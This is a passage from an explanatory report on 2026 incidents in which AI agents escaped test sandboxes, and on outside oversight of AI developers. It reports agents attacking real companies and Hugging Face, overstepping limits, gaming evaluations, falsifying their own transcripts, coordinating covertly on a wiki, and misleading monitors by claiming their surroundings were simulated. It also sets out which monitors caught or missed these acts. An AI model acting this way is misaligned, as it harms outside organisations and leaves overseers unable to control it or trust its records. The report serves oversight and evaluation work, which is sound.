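AISI still accepts some of the risk, but on stricter terms. In its *Incident Report*, AISI committed to requiring staff to justify internet access and to setting fine-grained limits on what agents can reach. It also promised live monitoring that can flag or block an action, and checks that the intended route to a solution works. Test designers now have to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it made these changes, with support from the UK's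 National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing by 1 October.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the thoroughness of AISI's report but asks why the institute was running agents on an open network, without better live monitoring, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The question is fair, and AISI's own cheating study makes it harder to answer.

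Anthropic also allows exceptions when a test of an unreleased model needs the internet. It works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Both organisations therefore now treat an open network as the exception.

As a compromise, evaluators can let agents reach only an approved list of sites. That might satisfy AISI's need for tools, but it doesn't remove the risk. OpenAI's shared package server was a compromise of this sort, and its agents got out through it. Each permitted connection is another one the evaluator has to secure. Simulated tools, like those of Seah and colleagues, avoid this problem but are much less useful for testing whether an attack works on real software.

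### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic went back to the transcripts of its first three incidents to see which of its monitors would have caught them. It did not replay the January incident.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) | Internal research model (scan of 9,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
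| Cyber safeguards from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, which checks each action before it runs | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads the transcript afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm |

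The two rows with the best results are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents to catch agents leaving a sandbox, so they ought to recognise these cases. The cyber safeguards reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have prevented the breaches by stopping the test itself. When staff scored only the agents' actions, not the instructions, the safeguards still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the internet, so evaluators can't use a filter like that in a capability test.

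Anthropic doesn't use auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, in hacking tests because it would flag too much. In a few restarts, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company after auto mode blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, but only in fairly simple ways, and Anthropic thinks auto mode would mostly have stopped it. Auto mode let through nearly everything the internal research model tried. Anthropic suspects this was because the attack looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

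Mythos 5 misled the offline monitor by reasoning that nothing around it was real. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions instead of 1%. But removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model's reasoning hadn't identified the harm. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have someone read whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

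According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test. That is plausible for the live monitors, but the replays give less reason to believe it of the offline monitor.

### Fewer escapes, but more of them unnoticed

The results for newer models look much better. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic put it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

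| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, and the scenarios were hard because an agent that respected the limits usually had to accept failure. Still, 3.1% of 1,800 is more than 50 escapes.

Results for Mythos 5.1 show how far such a number can depend on the test, and that a clean result on one test doesn't establish that a model will stay inside other sandboxes. In September Anthropic published results from a different test, made up of coding tasks that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the weakened sandbox in about a fifth of scenarios. During external testing, a partner also saw it exploit a flaw in a real sandbox to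 read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rates that incident as low severity.

AISI has also measured how often a model that has been told to escape can do so without setting off an alarm. The monitor could check the agent's actions but not its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded with no alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

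The 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Across all runs, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in about 16%. So the model seems much less inclined than its predecessors to leave a sandbox on its own initiative, but when it does try, an action-only monitor is more likely to miss it. An evaluator with a clean log from Mythos 5.2 should consider both findings.

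### What 1,000 clean runs can prove

Anthropic's July review found six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carries this same risk, p, and no run affects another, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is about 4% for 1,000 runs and about 99% for 100,000. On these assumptions, an evaluator with a small batch of runs will nearly always see a clean result, even though a developer that tests on Anthropic's scale should expect at least one breach.

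However, the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same challenge and hit the same real company. If each incident counts once, there are three events instead of six, and the chance of a breach in 100,000 runs falls to about 88%. All three events also depended on the open network at Irregular, and counting them as one mistake lowers the chance to about 51%. The estimate therefore ranges from 51% to 99%, depending on what counts as a separate event.

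Clustering also makes a clean result less informative. In an invented case, one challenge in 100 has a fault, and agents break out in a tenth of the runs on a faulty challenge, so on average one run in 1,000 ends in a breach. An evaluator who runs 1,000 different challenges once each has a 63% chance of seeing at least one breach. An evaluator who runs ten challenges 100 times each also completes 1,000 runs, but has a chance of just under 10%, because most sets of ten contain no faulty challenge.

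Suppose that 1,000 runs are independent and none shows a breach. If the true risk were 0.3% per run, this would happen only about one time in 20. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 0.3%, or one run in about 330. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives this limit approximately.) The limit is roughly 70 times the rate in Anthropic's records, which is one in 23,500. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below that rate would take about 70,000 clean runs.

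Even the 0.3% bound holds only if the detector catches every breach. A detector that catches half of them doubles the bound to 0.6%. Anthropic's July search found six of the seven runs now known, which by itself would raise the bound only to 0.35%. But the search missed the seventh because it left out a whole batch of transcripts, and adding more runs doesn't correct that kind of error. If a monitor misses every agent that insists its surroundings are fake, no number of clean runs can set an upper bound on breaches by such agents.

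One partial remedy is to test the detector on known cases. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. This is sensible because a collection of known examples can't include a kind of cheating that nobody has recognised yet.

The runs also have to be long enough. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found the real company. A test that stopped every run at 1,000 actions would have ended with a clean result.

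Anthropic's rate applies only to the mix of tests that produced it. In AISI's exercise, with the network open, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The models, tasks and networks all differed, so neither rate is much use for predicting the other.

### When the model suspects a test

A clean result also counts for less if the agent behaved well because it thought someone was checking. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests conduct rather than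 skill.

If the same share applied to the 1,000 clean runs, only about 40 would show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. With 40 clean runs, the upper bound on the risk is about 7% rather than 0.3%. This count is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it would have otherwise, but the evaluator usually can't tell whether it did.

The 96% may also understate the problem, since it counts only suspicion that the model put into words. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its August risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition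 student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

A model that suspects a test may become more careful if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but if it thinks nothing around it is real, it may become less careful, as the newer Claude models seemed to in Anthropic's simulation. An evaluator who knows only that the model suspected a test can't tell whether the measured rate of misbehavior is too low or too high.

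A model may behave badly in a test while saying that it is in a simulation. Anthropic points out that this is less worrying if the test environment makes it clear that it is simulated, because the model's inference is then justified. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway. AISI found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. AISI's recommendation seems safer, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way in July, when its targets were real.

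When a model suspects it is being tested, an evaluator should count bad conduct against it but give it only limited credit for good conduct. AISI (2026) also concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A closed network connection does this whatever the model believes. The escape test that Anthropic asks for is less reliable in this respect, because the model attacking the sandbox is usually the one being tested and could hold back.

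## What independent oversight of agents in use exists today?

Containment tests cover what an agent does during an evaluation. Developers also use agents every day to write code and run experiments on company machines, where agents need real access to be of much use. During 2026, outsiders began to see much more of this internal work. Their arrangements with developers differ in how much they see, how long they stay and what they may publish, and deeper access hasn't always come with more freedom to publish.

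### One report on four developers

The broadest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they had internally, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

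METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to shut one down. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were clearly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

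To assess agents' motives, METR relied mostly on real incidents, which it collected from developers' published documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and what it had done to hide this. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

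The evidence on opportunity included a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving agent and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI model has to do much of that planning in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That argument was reasonable in the spring, but it gets weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

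Overall, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The reassuring part of that judgement assumes that the company investigates. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misusing a shared server and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The report was also soon out of date. METR published it nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and by 26 May, a week after publication, OpenAI's agents had gained access to the internet. METR had warned that the danger would grow substantially within months, and it tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

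None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but a month later it again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four monitors its agents worst.

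### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The next exercise covered only OpenAI but went deeper. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at the company to test how it monitors its internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring.

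OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them. Their findings cover the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. A short return visit by the same two researchers could probably establish whether the vulnerabilities are fixed.

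### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to a more permanent arrangement, in which a team of outsiders would have ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

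Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a looser promise than Amodei's, since a company could partner with an evaluator and still show it very little.

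Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by the time it announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. Unlike the researchers in the OpenAI pilot, METR can publicly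 dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which another developer's agents attacked.

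Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison helps explain what the evaluators do each day, but a bank doesn't choose its supervisor, and Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has some operational dependence because it uses access and tokens from AI companies. A law could remove some of Anthropic's discretion, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for possible legislation.

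### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI named its embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are four research labs, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally.

Apollo's arrangement is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. The work covers four questions:

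- whether training gives models an incentive to do this
- whether evaluations can draw the behaviour out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

The other assignments vary considerably. METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish findings, but its job seems closer to consulting than to oversight.

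OpenAI says assessors may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on the evaluation. Most complaints are about OpenAI's control over who takes part in an assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work at OpenAI would be narrower than METR had proposed.

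NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee can't raise a safety concern with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI says that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

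Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and considers its partners credible, but concludes the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, since most employees can talk to a colleague without asking the company first. The pilot may still produce valuable findings, especially about training, which outsiders rarely get to examine.

### What redaction costs the reader

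METR's report of 5 November shows how little of the evidence may reach the public even when access is good. METR studied whether Anthropic's research was speeding up, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic says this project was separate from the embedded arrangement and began well before it.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks", as measured by benchmark scores, about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Its best guess was that AI itself was responsible for much of the speedup. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, though it said its view had changed during the study and it might have missed some.

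METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR said the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

The missing evidence matters because the headline figure could mislead. NDTV reports METR's caveats that the speed-up might be confined to tasks a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure look too large. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points. With the full report, another researcher could examine the earlier figures and see how METR divided the speed-up among computing power, data and better methods. Readers of the public version have little way to judge how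 serious these doubts are.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. The argument has some merit, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone racing to build more powerful models. But it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

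Even with redactions, the report gave the public information that Anthropic hadn't. In it, METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a criticism that Anthropic let stand.

### Four levels of assurance

Arrangements vary so much that readers can't tell from the term "independent assessment" how much to trust the result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the differences explicit. An audit's level depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

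At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. This was the highest level reached in practice in January, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. An AAL-2 audit uses more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors assume even less and cover a fuller range of systems, internal processes and risks. An AAL-4 audit is continuous and can rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about anything important. The paper judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

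Nobody has formally graded the 2026 arrangements, but the outline is clear enough for a rough placement.

| Arrangement | Outsiders and duration | What they can see | What they can publish | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR; four-week window | Best internal models with raw chain of thought; companies' accounts of use and monitoring | A full report, without non-public details that companies withheld | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
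| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Two researchers; three weeks | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact | AAL-1 |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed | METR; 11 weeks of data | Internal data and staff interviews | A report without most of the best evidence | AAL-1 |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Six METR staff; ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions | Could reach AAL-2 |
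| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Public reports, including the limits on the work | AAL-1, perhaps approaching AAL-2 |

The Frontier Risk Report is hard to classify because it covered whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but relied on those companies to describe their own monitoring. The researchers in the OpenAI pilot could read the code themselves, so they relied less on OpenAI's own account, but they examined only one system. The study of research speed was also narrow, and it used data that Anthropic provided. METR's embedded team is the best candidate for AAL-2 because it can look across the company and check what staff say against internal records. Whether it reaches that level will depend on what the team manages to examine. Apollo will follow models from training into internal use, which is broader than testing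 one finished system, but OpenAI chooses the models and the staff.

None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-4. Anthropic accidentally overlooked a batch of transcripts in its July review, but an evaluator who relies on the developer for the files couldn't have distinguished that from deliberate concealment.

The scale has two limits. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many co-authors, so some of the organisations it would measure helped write it. Its levels also describe how sure the auditor can be, and the public may be much less sure. Under the paper's proposal, auditors can publish a redacted report while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full one. A future AAL-3 audit could therefore leave an ordinary reader with no more evidence than METR's November report did.

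### Agents in customers' hands

Most of this oversight concerns agents that developers use themselves, or models still in training. Once a developer sells an agent, the evidence of what it does is spread across thousands of customers, and METR's embedded team can't see customer data. Customers have good reason to want this restriction, since they never agreed to let a nonprofit read their files. But it means that METR may be able to study an agent working on Anthropic's code but not the same agent working in a hospital's billing office.

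Outsiders can buy access to a released agent and test it on their own tasks. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments depend on public information and products. They warn that any audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and its surrounding software, and people change how they use it. They suggest combining periodic audits with automated checks of the released model's behavior.

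Usage data would be more direct evidence. The developer can look for patterns across very many real sessions, but outsiders generally have to accept its choice of questions and its summary of the answers. METR had this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Its earlier research had shown that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. A study of customers would face the same difficulties, and an outside reviewer would have fewer ways to follow up.

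Incident databases collect known cases of misbehaviour so that people can compare them. METR's collection for the Frontier Risk Report, for example, drew on published reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. When a customer's agent misbehaves, the case enters such a collection only if someone notices and reports it. Victims often don't notice, as Anthropic found when it contacted the organisations its models had broken into. A low count of customer incidents is therefore weak evidence that customers' agents behave well.

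An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests so that a website can tell which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. An identifier would have let the police in Philadelphia see that the false tip came from software and contact Anthropic straight away. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because an agent that has stolen credentials can also drop its label or copy someone else's. Identifiers work best for agents that make honest mistakes, which may well be the most common problem among customers.

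Whoever runs an agent usually keeps the most complete record of it. After the July attack, Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did, but only OpenAI had their reasoning. When a customer runs the agent, the records may be split among the developer, the customer and the organisation the agent affected. An outside investigator then needs all three to cooperate, or a legal means to compel them.

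Logs are also useful only if the agent can't alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their actions. Anthropic could replay its incidents step by step because it had kept its test transcripts, but a business that buys an agent may not have kept comparable records.

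## How did outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident, and what could they not check?

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and four days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to share complete records of the attack so that independent researchers could work out what had happened (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, and the two nonprofits published a 91-page report on 26 August. Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from that report. It describes the investigators' methods in enough detail for readers to see fairly well which findings the investigators checked and which they took on OpenAI's word.

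### Six days at OpenAI

Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work with two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI at first offered them two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August, for a total of six.

The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
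- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published the day before the agreement, in a post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a reasonable request, though the answer was likely to shift some of the blame onto the benchmark.

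The investigators concluded that the benchmark's impossible tasks contributed to the incident. They cite an estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Models may have "solved" some of these by other routes, which would explain why OpenAI counted only 22% that no model had ever solved. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, on the same day as their own, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

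OpenAI paid nothing for the work but gave the investigators free credits to use its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, or about $22,000 per person per day on site. METR's policy rules out payment for this kind of assessment but allows free model use. The investigators spent the credits on reading OpenAI's data, so they were hardly income, but OpenAI controlled the supply. On the first visit, it let them process 40 million tokens a minute. It later raised the limit to 180 million and then 400 million, which helped them get through the largest set of transcripts in two days.

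OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the main model's training and the size of the agents' budgets. In their redaction statement, the investigators said that apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

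OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. Some of the comments did not concern confidentiality, and the investigators made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

### What the agreement left out

The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was therefore nearly right when it objected, in a letter of 9 September citing The New York Times, that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week.

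OpenAI gave reasons for both dates. It said an agent first gained administrator control of the shared package server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those are sensible limits for a study of that attack alone, but the investigators could not examine the earlier messages that agents had been leaving one another since May, or how agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

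The agreement also excluded several subjects:

- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

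The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations into the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and into how training and deployment had produced them. The August report covers what the agents wrote about their motives but not where those motives came from.

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used it as a message board for about two months, swapping tips on how to cheat in evaluations. The research group Nightingale counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The investigators' agreement would have excluded the wiki from their report anyway, because all seven questions concerned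 the Hugging Face attack.

The public has mainly OpenAI's account of the subjects that the agreement excluded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that outside advisers engaged by OpenAI, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators had two main bodies of evidence. One was a copy of the storage area that agents had turned into their main message board. About 1.2 million of its roughly 20 million entries had the prefix agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After joining the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They estimated a few thousand more remained unsorted, which brought the total to more than 70,000.

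OpenAI made this copy on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the machines running the server and could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier in the month but saw none succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out because they had no transcripts from after 13 July.

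The outside investigators also had transcripts containing the agents' raw chain of thought. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 and then roughly 200 more. It had selected these 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts selected this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but they can't reliably show how many agents saw the message board and did something else.

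After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the senders of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then checked about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for senders the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts included the senders of roughly 30% of these messages, so the investigators had spent two visits studying less than a third of the attack.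 On 12 August, OpenAI invited them back to see more.

This time OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs of the two models involved from 7 to 13 July and supplied every transcript that mentioned the message board. The investigators already had some of these 1,196 transcripts, and the new ones brought their total to about 1,300.

The larger set changed the report a good deal. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With nearly all the senders and readers available, they could follow assignments from one agent to the next and work out when each project had started. They also discovered that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was usually the name of the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They did not learn until the third visit that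 agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Even this set had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a command's output. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours. The test slightly understates the method's error, because known times tend to cluster and estimates go wrong in the gaps between clusters.

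### Tracing 100 messages to their senders

The investigators then repeated the completeness check on the full set. They drew another 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments, and had AI agents search every transcript for the sender of each one. The appendix gives these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
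| Found the agent, but a system reset erased that part of its activity | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose automatic script probably sent the message, but not the moment it did so | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

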